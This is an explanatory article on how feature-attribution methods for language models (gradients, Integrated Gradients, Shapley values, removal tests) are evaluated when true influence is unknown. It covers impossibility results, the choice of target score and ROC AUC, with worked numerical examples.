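# Evaluating feature-attribution methods for language models when true influence is unknown

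## What is a feature attribution for a language model, and why can it not be checked against true influence?

A feature attribution is a set of numbers, one for each part of a model's input, meant to measure how much each part influenced the model's output. For a language model, the input is a prompt, whose parts are usually words, word fragments or sentences, and the output is the text the model generates. People compute attributions to find out whether a wrong claim in a summary came from the source document, which of several retrieved documents contributed to an answer, or whether a planted passage influenced the response. Researchers developed many of the methods for classifiers, which return one score for each input, such as the probability that a photograph shows a dog, and later adapted them to generated text.

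There is no record of how much each word actually influenced a response, so we cannot directly check whether an attribution is correct. This is partly because of how language models generate text and partly because of what attribution methods compute.

### How a language model generates a response

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it takes in all the tokens so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

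A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number T before the softmax. A T below 1 sharpens the distribution (at T = 0.5 the toy probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02), and a T above 1 flattens it. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. Top-p or nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed p, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) puts p between 0.9 and 0.95. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that divides these tokens' positive logits, and multiplies their negative ones, by a factor of typically 1.1 to 1.3.

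The chosen token joins the input and the model repeats the step. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the response so far. Logarithms turn that product into a sum:

log p(y₁ … yₘ | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the response. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its log-probability (with natural logarithms) is about −1.02.

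An attribution method needs a single number to explain, the target score. This may be the log-probability of one token or of the whole response. A classifier leaves little room for confusion here, but a language model leaves a lot, because each generated token is an output and also an input for every later token, as Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, points out. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the French words already on the page help to predict "noir", and so does the English word "black". The analyst has to decide whether the French words may receive a share of the credit. (Nguyen's name for the full set of such decisions is an Attribution Contract.)

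### What the methods compute

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Gradient methods compute the gradient, which measures how fast the target score would change if those numbers changed slightly. The analyst can use the size of the gradient as a token's attribution, or multiply the gradient by the embedding entry by entry and add up the results (gradient × input). Both versions are based only on tiny changes, so when the model already gives its answer a probability near 1, the gradient can be close to zero even for a word the answer depends on.

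Integrated Gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by averaging gradients over a path. The path starts at a baseline input that stands for the absence of information, which for text can be an embedding of zeros, and runs in a straight line to the real input:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the target score, x the real input and b the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. The attributions satisfy completeness, which means they add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the scores at the real input and the baseline.

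Attention weights also come from inside the model. In a transformer, the usual design for a language model, they set how strongly each position draws on each earlier one. Using them as attributions takes almost no extra computation, but they do not measure an effect on the output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that attention had given accurate attributions for certain models and highly inaccurate ones for others. Another practical obstacle is that companies that sell access to a model through an interface do not expose its gradients or attention weights, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) observes.

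Leave-one-out removal needs only the target score. The analyst computes the score for the full prompt, removes one token, computes it again and records the difference. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) use the log-probability of the response as their main example of a score, keeping the response fixed when a token is removed. The model must be run again for each removed token, so a prompt of n tokens needs n such runs. Liaw and colleagues proved that, if the target score is smooth enough in a sense they define, an algorithm can estimate all n differences with a number of runs that depends on the desired accuracy, not on the prompt's length.

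Surrogate methods replace the model with a simpler one that behaves similarly on prompts close to a given prompt. LIME, the best-known, removes many random subsets of words, records the target score each time and fits a linear model to the results. Each word's coefficient is its attribution. ContextCite removes passages from the context and fits a sparse surrogate, in which most coefficients are zero. Liaw and colleagues warn that such shortcuts can fail when pieces of context interact.

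Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it. If the words of a prompt are added one at a time, a word's Shapley value is the average rise in the target score when that word is added, taken over all possible orders. Twenty words have more than a million subsets, so in practice people approximate these values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several ways to do this, including random sampling of feature combinations and KernelSHAP, a weighted linear regression. KernelSHAP belongs to the SHAP family of methods, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced.

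### Why no true influence is on record

To say that a word influenced a response is to say that the response would have been different, or less probable, without that word. A developer can store every weight and every intermediate calculation behind the response, but those calculations cover only the prompt the model was given. An analyst can run the model on an alternative prompt and learn exactly what happens with that one, but more than one prompt could count as the original "without the word."

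An analyst can remove a word from a prompt by deleting it, replacing it with a mask symbol or another word, or setting its embedding to zero. These methods are called removal operators. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how unnatural the altered text becomes. They used KernelSHAP to find the important tokens in sentences from film reviews, altered those tokens, and counted the new sentences whose probability under the model fell outside the range that covers 99 per cent of the originals. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, a small open model, deletion pushed 81 per cent of sentences out of that range, and an "unknown word" symbol pushed out nearly all of them. When a second language model rewrote the tokens into fluent alternatives, the share was between 2 and 6 per cent. For a copy of Gemma-2b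 with extra training on the task, none of the operators had much effect. So a drop in the target score after a deletion may reflect the word's importance, the model's difficulty with broken text, or both, in proportions that vary by model.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of feature-attribution methods, uses the term "value function" for the rule that determines the model's score when only some features are present. One common rule replaces the missing features with values from a reference distribution, regardless of the remaining features. Another replaces them with values that are likely given the remaining features. The two rules agree only if the features are independent, which the words in a sentence are not.

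Words also act jointly, which would be a problem even if everyone agreed on a removal operator. Suppose a model is asked for the sentiment of the review "A dull, tedious film", and it answers "negative" with probability 1 if the review contains at least one of "dull" and "tedious", and with probability 0 if it contains neither. Removing either word alone leaves the probability at 1 because the other word is still there, but removing both lowers it to 0.

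| Method | "dull" | "tedious" | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the full prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Linear surrogate | ½ | ½ | 1 |

For the Shapley value, the word added first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, and each word comes first in half of the orders. The gradient methods need a smooth version of the model, so a and b run from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present), and the score is a + b − ab. The gradient for a is 1 − b, which is 0 at the full prompt and averages ½ on the straight path from no words to both. The surrogate is an ordinary least-squares fit to the four possible versions of the review, weighted equally.

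All of these numbers are calculated correctly. The zeros are correct for the effect of removing one word alone, and the halves are a reasonable way to split a joint effect. But if the model is changed to answer "negative" only when both words are present, removing either word reverses the answer. Leave-one-out then gives each word a 1, while Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and the surrogate still give each word ½. Someone who sees only the halves therefore cannot tell whether deleting "dull" would change the answer.

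In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue that repeating a piece of information should not make it more important. They score each piece of context by the information it adds about the output beyond what the rest of the context already supplies. In their example, a walker asks the way to a café, and persons A and B give the same directions. Sengupta and colleagues want an explanation to give A the credit and B almost none. But they also prove that their formula gives two exact duplicates a score of zero, since each makes the other unnecessary. The formula can't favor A because A and B differ only in who spoke first, and it ignores order.

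Redundancy also occurs inside trained networks. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports the same pattern in transformer components rather than words in a prompt. On a sorting task, disabling components of one group singly changed accuracy by an average of 3.1 per cent, while disabling the group together reduced it by 43.8 per cent. A single number per word works best when each word contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, list that independence among the assumptions behind heat-map explanations, though they say they do not necessarily endorse it.

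### Why axioms do not fill the gap

Many researchers justify an attribution method by listing properties, or axioms, that any sensible attribution should have and proving that the method has them. *The Explanation Game* (2019) says that several methods are justified this way because attributions are hard to evaluate empirically. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) discusses completeness and two other axioms. Under the dummy axiom, a feature with no effect on the model gets an attribution of zero. Under implementation invariance, attributions depend only on the function a network computes and not on how the network is built.

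Such proofs are attractive because they hold for every dataset. However, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) showed that they may not help at all in predicting what a model will do when the attribution method is both complete and linear. This important class includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear in this sense if, when the model's score is a plain sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

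Bilodeau and colleagues set up the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user sees the attributions for one input and must decide between two accounts of how the model behaves when one feature moves a little: for example, that the score rises with the feature, or that it falls. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first account when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the user switches to the second account when that one is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit the account in question. The theorem is that, for any complete and linear method and any rule for reading its output,

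specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip reaches ½ + ½ = 1. So does a user who ignores the attribution and always gives the same answer.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. As the feature increases from 0 to 1, one model's score rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Completeness requires the attribution to be f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models. Yet near the input, raising the feature raises the first model's score and lowers the second's. No rule based only on the attribution can tell the two models apart. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

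The theorem requires that the baseline reach outside the small range the user cares about, and that the class of possible models include functions that bend outside that range, as neural networks of reasonable size can. The proof is for continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. That extension does not cover the most common way of analysing a prompt, which treats each word as either present or absent, but the two sentiment models with identical halves show that the same kind of failure happens there too.

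A worst case need not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. One task, recourse, was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature, such as an applicant's income, would increase the model's output. Another was to tell whether the model reacts to a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks but no better on images. None of the networks was a language model, so the results suggest that these methods might also fail on language models but don't show how well they work there.

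The paper also proves that the gradient always correctly answers one very local question, whether the score responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature, while complete and linear methods can fail. A user who can state the question precisely can also skip attribution and query the model, though this can take many runs. For ten features and a model whose score cannot change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs detect a reaction to a 5 per cent change with perfect specificity and over 90 per cent sensitivity.

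A later result limits rankings too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a proof checked by the program Lean, that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, as the paper defines those terms. Sarpong and Commey state more generally that every feature-attribution method depends on assumptions.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the two substitutes for truth

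Asking people whether an attribution looks right measures its plausibility, or how convincing they find it. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system, because the nicer-looking explanations go with the correct answers, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

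Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. They also reject the use of human-made labels in these tests. Such labels mark the words that ought to matter, but a model may reach the right answer by relying on other words, and its wrong answers also need explaining.

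In practice, an explanation can agree more with people's judgments and still be less faithful to the model. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared attributions from attention and gradients with the simpler approach of prompting the model to name the words that mattered. On short medical biographies, the words that Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, named matched human highlights with an F1 score of up to 59. (F1 combines the share of chosen words that people highlighted with the share of highlighted words that were chosen.) The best attribution method reached 39, and random words 22. Yet across the paper's experiments the prompted answers were generally less faithful than the attributions, so ranking the methods by agreement with people would have favored the less faithful approach.

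Because true influence is unknown, researchers compare methods using two substitutes. The first is the proxy label, a yes-or-no mark for whether a word should matter. Human highlights are the usual example, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats agreement with them as a proxy for plausibility. The second is the removal test, in which the experimenter changes the prompt as the attribution suggests and measures how the target score changes. Sun describes the two standard versions. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence drops when the high-scoring words are removed, and sufficiency tests whether those words alone preserve the prediction.

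Removal tests measure the model's behaviour rather than human opinion, which brings them closer to faithfulness, but they also have the difficulties of removal. An attribution that highlights only "dull" in the review of the dull, tedious film scores perfectly on sufficiency, since that word alone keeps the answer at "negative". It fails completely on comprehensiveness, because "tedious" still keeps the answer at "negative" after "dull" is removed.

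## What must be fixed before two attributions can be compared?

Two attributions of the same response can disagree because one method is less accurate, or because the analysts measured different things. Both analysts have to use the same attribution setting to rule out the second explanation. Nguyen divides the setting into five choices: the target score, what the analyst holds fixed, the output to explain, the process that generated it, and the features eligible to receive credit.

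Holding a token fixed means keeping it in the input at its real value throughout the analysis, so the model still processes it. With Integrated Gradients, the analyst does this by giving the token the same embedding in the baseline as in the real input. The factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) is then zero, so the token's attribution is also zero.

The generation process matters because not every language model writes from left to right. A masked-diffusion model starts from a sequence of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, so it has no "next token" to explain. If such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an analyst can ask which prompt words led to "Paris" and in which round the model settled on it. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measures the prompt's influence by comparing the model's internal state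 with and without the prompt, while holding the tokens generated so far fixed.

### Three questions about one translation

Nguyen uses the earlier example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir" to show that one method, applied to one response, can have at least three correct results.

| What the analyst wants to know | Target score | Held fixed | Eligible features | Where credit should go |
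| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What helped to predict "noir"? | log-probability of "noir" | nothing | prompt and "Le chien est" | largely to "Le chien est" |
| Which prompt words helped to predict "noir", given the French so far? | log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | prompt | mainly to "black" |
| Which prompt words helped to produce the translation? | log-probability of the whole response | the whole response | prompt | to "black", "dog" and any other word that made part of the translation likelier |

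The whole-response score is a sum over tokens, so for many methods its attributions are sums too. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines a prompt token's importance as the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability given the full prompt and its probability without the information from that token. If the response has probability 0.36 with the token and 0.09 without it, the importance is log 4, or about 1.39. This importance is exactly the sum of one contribution for each generated token. Probabilities and logits do not add up to a response's score in this way.

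Dropping the French words from the full map may not give the prompt-only result for "noir", because holding those words fixed can change the order of the English words. In the film-review example, either word alone was enough, and the score was a + b − ab. The same score can apply when a is a word in the prompt and b is a word the model has already generated. When both can vary, Integrated Gradients gives each of them ½. If b is fixed at 1, the score is 1 whatever the value of a, so a gets 0. Other prompt words that do not overlap with b keep their credit and can move ahead of a.

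### How much credit goes to the model's own words

Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, using 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset. The model answered with greedy decoding in at most 16 tokens. Nguyen computed Integrated Gradients for the logit of each generated token, with a baseline of zero embeddings, and summed the absolute values of the attributions to get the attribution mass.

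On average, the model's own earlier tokens received 29 per cent of the mass, the question 25 per cent and the system prompt 10 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent fell on formatting tokens, much of it on the marker that opens the text. Such a marker often acts as an attention sink, a position that draws attention despite having no content.

When Nguyen held the earlier tokens fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed. Its Spearman correlation with the original ranking was 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The two lists of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens shared 56 per cent of their tokens.

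These shares make it easy to misread a map. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and an engineer computes an attribution over both the source document and the summary so far. Most of the mass falls on the summary, so the engineer concludes that the source did not contribute to the error. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The map correctly shows what helped to predict the next token, but the engineer wanted to know which part of the source led to the invented fact. To find that out, the engineer has to hold the summary fixed and make only the source eligible for attribution. With the first map, the engineer would investigate the model's decoding; with the second, a passage in the document.

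Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that prompt-only attributions discard any influence that passes through tokens the model generated earlier. Suppose a model works out an intermediate result entirely from prompt word P, and its final answer draws 80 per cent on that result and 20 per cent on prompt word Q. Attributing the final answer directly to the prompt gives P no credit. Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, attributes each generated token to everything before it, sets negative values to zero, and scales each token's incoming credit to add up to 1. It then passes the credit back along every path to the prompt, which gives P 0.8 and Q 0.2 in this example.

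Walker and Ewetz report average gains of up to 40 per cent for CAGE over direct attributions. CAGE is attractive for long chains of reasoning, where much of the prompt's influence passes through intermediate steps. However, its scores depend on two simplifications: it discards evidence against a token and assumes that influence passes along linearly. P's score of 0 under direct attribution can also be correct, because changing P may have no effect on the final answer when the intermediate result is held fixed.

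### Why the target score can reorder the words

Two analysts can agree on the token to explain and the features that may receive credit, yet attribute different scores, such as the token's logit and its log-probability. Attribution concerns what happens when the prompt changes, and these scores can change differently, even though the token with the highest logit for a given prompt also has the highest probability and log-probability.

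Write z_c for the logit of the chosen token, p_c for its probability, and j for any token in the vocabulary. By the definition of the softmax,

log p_c = z_c − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The subtracted term depends on every logit, and so on the prompt. If x is one entry of an input embedding, the gradients are

∂ log p_c/∂x = ∂z_c/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x

∂p_c/∂x = p_c × ∂ log p_c/∂x

The gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the chosen logit minus a weighted average of the gradients of all logits. An input word that raises every logit equally can greatly increase the chosen logit without changing the probabilities.

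The three-token vocabulary with logits of 2, 1 and 0 shows how this reverses a ranking. Suppose strengthening input word u raises all three logits at a rate of 3, while strengthening word v raises only the top token's logit, at a rate of 1.

| Target score | Gradient for u | Gradient for v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit | 3 | 1 |
| Log-probability | 0 | 0.33 |
| Probability | 0 | 0.22 |

Going from log-probability to probability multiplies both gradients by the same number, here 0.67, so a plain gradient keeps the words in the same order. Leave-one-out does too, because a removal that lowers the probability more also lowers its logarithm more. Integrated Gradients can reverse the order because it averages gradients over a path on which p_c changes. Suppose word A takes the probability from 0.001 to 0.1 in the first half of the path, and word B takes it from 0.1 to 0.9 in the second half. In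 log-probability, A gets log 100, about 4.6, and B gets log 9, about 2.2. In probability, A gets 0.099 and B gets 0.8.

On OLMoE, Nguyen found large disagreements between all three scores of the same token.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

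The lowest agreement, 0.47, is between the two scores for which a plain gradient or leave-one-out would give identical rankings for any single token. This value therefore reflects how much the results depend on the path used by Integrated Gradients, and it should not be generalized to other methods.

Researchers working on image classifiers have argued for years about whether to use logits or probabilities as the score for attribution. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same arbitrary function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily while leaving the model's probabilities the same. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applied this to a classifier that recognised a soccer ball. The alteration badly distorted heatmaps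 based on the logits but did not change those based on the probabilities.

The argument for using logits is that probabilities saturate. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the DeepLIFT paper, gives the example of a model that adds two features and turns the sum into a probability. With features of 50 and 0, the probability is almost 1 and the first feature gets a credit of 0.5. With 100 and 100, the probability is still almost 1, so the two features split the same total credit and the first gets only 0.25, although its value has doubled. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) consider the problems with both and generally favour probabilities, particularly for methods that integrate along a path, but allow that logits may suit methods whose gradients vanish near saturation. They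 also suggest that log-probabilities deserve more attention.

For generated text, the log-probability seems the better default because it is unaffected by changes that shift every token's logit equally, and because the tokens' log-probabilities sum to that of the whole response. Nguyen's main experiments used the logit, so the 29 and 25 per cent figures may include influence that raised or lowered all tokens' logits together.

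Another way to cancel a common change is to explain the difference between two tokens' logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, did this with GPT-2, given the prompt "Can you stop the dog from". The important word was "dog" when they asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" when they asked why it predicted "barking" instead of "walking". An ordinary gradient × input explanation of "barking" usually gives the most credit to the word just before it, which helps determine the grammar but provides little information about which verb to choose.

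### Completeness and its residual

Integrated Gradients should satisfy completeness, but in practice its attributions can miss the required total. The completeness residual is the size of the gap:

residual = |Σᵢ Aᵢ − (f(x) − f(b))|

Nguyen adds up the residuals for all the tokens in an answer and divides by the sum of the tokens' absolute score differences. Zero means the attributions fully account for the score differences, and a value above 100 per cent means the total error is larger than the total change the attributions are supposed to explain.

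Some residual is normal because software only approximates the integral. This approximation error shrinks as the number of steps increases. In *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which describes a variant of the method, the residual on synthetic data roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled.

OLMoE has a further problem because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain many small networks (experts), and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. As the input moves from the baseline to the real prompt, the router can switch experts and make the target score jump. The completeness proof in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* requires a continuous function, so it does not cover these jumps. If the score rises smoothly by 1.5 along the path and jumps by another 0.5 at a switch, the gradients account for only the 1.5. The residual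 stays at 25 per cent of the total change, however many steps the software takes.

To test whether routing was responsible, Nguyen compared two versions of the calculation on 60 questions. In one, the router selected experts again at every step. In the other, it kept the experts it had selected for the real prompt, although their weights could still vary.

| Integration steps | Median residual, routing recomputed | Median residual, routing frozen |
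| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

Freezing the routing lowered the residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200. With recomputed routing, the residual was also erratic, at 56 per cent with 20 steps before rising to 121 per cent. Since the model, prompts and target score were the same in both versions, this is good evidence that switching experts caused most of the failure. The code produced almost no error on a linear model, where the right answer is known, so a bug is unlikely. Smaller trials on two other mixture-of-experts models supported the same conclusion.

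Nguyen also tried a masked-diffusion model, Steerling-8B, which fixes the order in which it fills in blanks during generation. Its residual generally fell as the number of steps increased, reaching 13 per cent at 2,048 steps in one version. That fits the explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the process.

The incomplete attributions on OLMoE still ranked tokens usefully. They beat random orderings on 91 per cent of target tokens in a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked tokens first, and on 78 per cent in an insertion test, which restores those tokens first. The residual correlated only weakly with success, with rank correlations of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion.

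A method can fail completeness, meaning that its attributions do not sum to the score difference, and still rank tokens correctly. If the correct attributions are 5, 3 and 1, a method that returns 10, 6 and 2 overstates the total by 100 per cent but gets the order right. A method that gave the whole score difference to the first token of every prompt would be complete but useless. Completeness matters when someone wants to use the sizes of the attributions, for example to say that a document supplied 40 per cent of the change in score. It matters little for finding the most important words. However, beating random orderings is not enough to show that a method's rankings are good.

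A method can also satisfy completeness exactly without ranking best. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on the original prompt and on a version with the chosen tokens masked, then divides the difference in score among those tokens layer by layer, so that their contributions always add up to that difference. In one deletion test on Qwen3-8B, it had the best average result on 10 of 13 tasks. An earlier method, FlashTrace, did better on the other three, which require the model to look up several items at once.

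Nguyen's attributions all come from Integrated Gradients, and the mass shares and rank correlations come from one model and very short answers. The zero baseline may also have affected these figures. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined a similar path in another language model and found that near the baseline, where the input resembles no real text, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest positions. This could explain part of the 36 per cent on OLMoE's formatting tokens. The exact figures may not hold for other models and methods, but the algebra behind the choice of score does, and so does the difference between the questions about "noir".

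### Matching the evaluation to the setting

Nguyen concludes that a removal test should change only the eligible features, keep everything else fixed, and measure the same target score that the attribution explains. To test a prompt-only attribution of "noir", the experimenter removes "black" from the prompt, leaves "Le chien est" in place, and measures the log-probability of "noir" again. Removing "chien" as well would test a feature that was not eligible for credit. For a whole response, the experimenter has to re-score the original text, because letting the model write a new translation would measure how the prompt affects what the model would write next time.

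Liang and colleagues follow this rule closely. Their target score is the log-probability of the stored response, including its reasoning and end marker. They replace only the chosen prompt tokens, always with that same marker, and re-score the same response after each of 20 steps. Naming the replacement is important because Nguyen's five choices do not explicitly include a baseline or removal operator, so two analysts could agree on all five and still be dividing different score differences among the input features.

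The rule conflicts with another recommendation when the target score is a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend using probabilities or accuracy in removal tests on classifiers, since a logit can change without changing the model's decision. An analyst who follows both recommendations has to compute the attribution for a probability or log-probability instead of a logit.

An attribution computed for one score can be a good guide to another. Liu and colleagues computed attributions for three targets: one token's logit, the whole distribution over next tokens, and the model's confidence. They then removed the top-ranked tokens and measured the log-probability of the correct word, in six models and two datasets. The attributions for the distribution or for confidence, which never use the correct word, significantly beat the best established gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model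 and dataset. The test should therefore use the score the analyst wants to know about, even if the attribution was computed for a different one.

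## How is a ROC curve drawn from attribution scores, and what does its area mean?

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how well a ranking separates labelled items from unlabelled ones. To evaluate an attribution, an analyst ranks the words of a prompt by their scores and compares the ranking with proxy labels. The area under the curve (ROC AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen labelled word scores higher than a randomly chosen unlabelled one, with ties counted as half.

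*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" and labels the words "meaning" and "life". Suppose a method gives the six words, in order, the made-up scores 0.20, 0.05, 0.02, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.15.

The analyst picks a threshold and highlights every word that scores at least that much. The true positive rate is the share of labelled words that the threshold highlights, and the false positive rate is the share of unlabelled words that it highlights. Lowering the threshold adds one word at a time:

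| Threshold | Word added | Labelled? | True positive rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| above 0.40 | none | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | meaning | yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.20 | What | no | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | life | yes | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | of | no | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | is | no | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | the | no | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate (vertical) against the false positive rate (horizontal). Each of the two labelled words moves the curve up by ½, and each of the four unlabelled words moves it right by ¼. The area under the curve is therefore made of four strips of width ¼, one for each unlabelled word. The strip for "What" has a height of 0.5 and the other three have a height of 1, so the area is ¼ × (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.875.

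The height of a strip is the share of labelled words that score higher than that strip's unlabelled word. Averaging the heights gives the share of all labelled–unlabelled pairs that the method puts in the right order:

AUC = (1 / PN) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ( [sᵢ > sⱼ] + ½ [sᵢ = sⱼ] )

Here i runs over the P labelled words, j runs over the N unlabelled words, s is a word's score, and a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The example has 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. "Meaning" scores higher than all four unlabelled words, and "life" scores higher than three but lower than "What", so 7 of the 8 pairs are in the right order. An AUC of 1 means that every labelled word outranks every unlabelled one, 0 means the reverse, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

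The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling or squaring them (if they are all positive) doesn't change it. You also can't tell from a high AUC how many words to highlight. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network, ExpNet, to predict human highlights from the attention weights of BERT, an older language model often used for classification. ExpNet had the highest F1 on all three test datasets, but some gradient-based methods had slightly higher ROC AUCs on two of them. Part of ExpNet's F1 advantage may come from the cut-off, because it could highlight a different number of words in each text, while the other methods highlighted a fixed number for each dataset.

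### A different area with the same name

Some papers also use "AUC" for the area under a perturbation curve, which shows how a model's output changes as the experimenter removes or restores words. Huang and Chan (2026) summarise such curves this way in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.

| | ROC AUC | Perturbation-curve area |
| --- | --- | --- |
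| Horizontal axis | false positive rate | share of words removed or restored |
| Vertical axis | true positive rate | model output, or the change in it |
| What it requires | proxy labels | more runs of the model |
| Score of random attributions | 0.5 on average | varies with the model and prompt |

A method that ranks "meaning" and "life" at the top gets a ROC AUC of 1 even if removing both words has no effect on the response. A perturbation-curve area of 0.875 doesn't mean that the method ordered seven of every eight pairs correctly. A perturbation-curve area may even exceed 1, since one of the measures Huang and Chan plot can exceed 1. A paper that reports an "AUC" should therefore name the curve.

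### How much one prompt can tell

Random scores would give an AUC of at least 0.875 in this example 13 per cent of the time. The two labelled words can occupy the six ranks in 15 ways, which are all equally likely if the scores are random. Only two of the 15 give an AUC that high. Ranks 1 and 2 give an AUC of 1, and ranks 1 and 3 give 0.875. Even a perfect AUC has a 7 per cent chance of arising at random, so no attribution of this prompt could be statistically significant at the customary 5 per cent level.

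The AUC also depends heavily on single labels, even when the attribution scores stay the same. If an annotator thinks the question word matters and labels "What" as well, there are 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, all in the right order, and the AUC rises to 1. If an annotator labels only "life", the AUC falls to 0.6, because "life" scores higher than three of the other five words.

If no scores are tied, the AUC of a random ordering has a standard deviation of

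√( (P + N + 1) / (12PN) )

This is 0.27 for two labelled and four unlabelled words, and 0.08 for 20 labelled and 40 unlabelled words. Single short prompts will therefore produce very high and very low areas even when a method is no better than chance.

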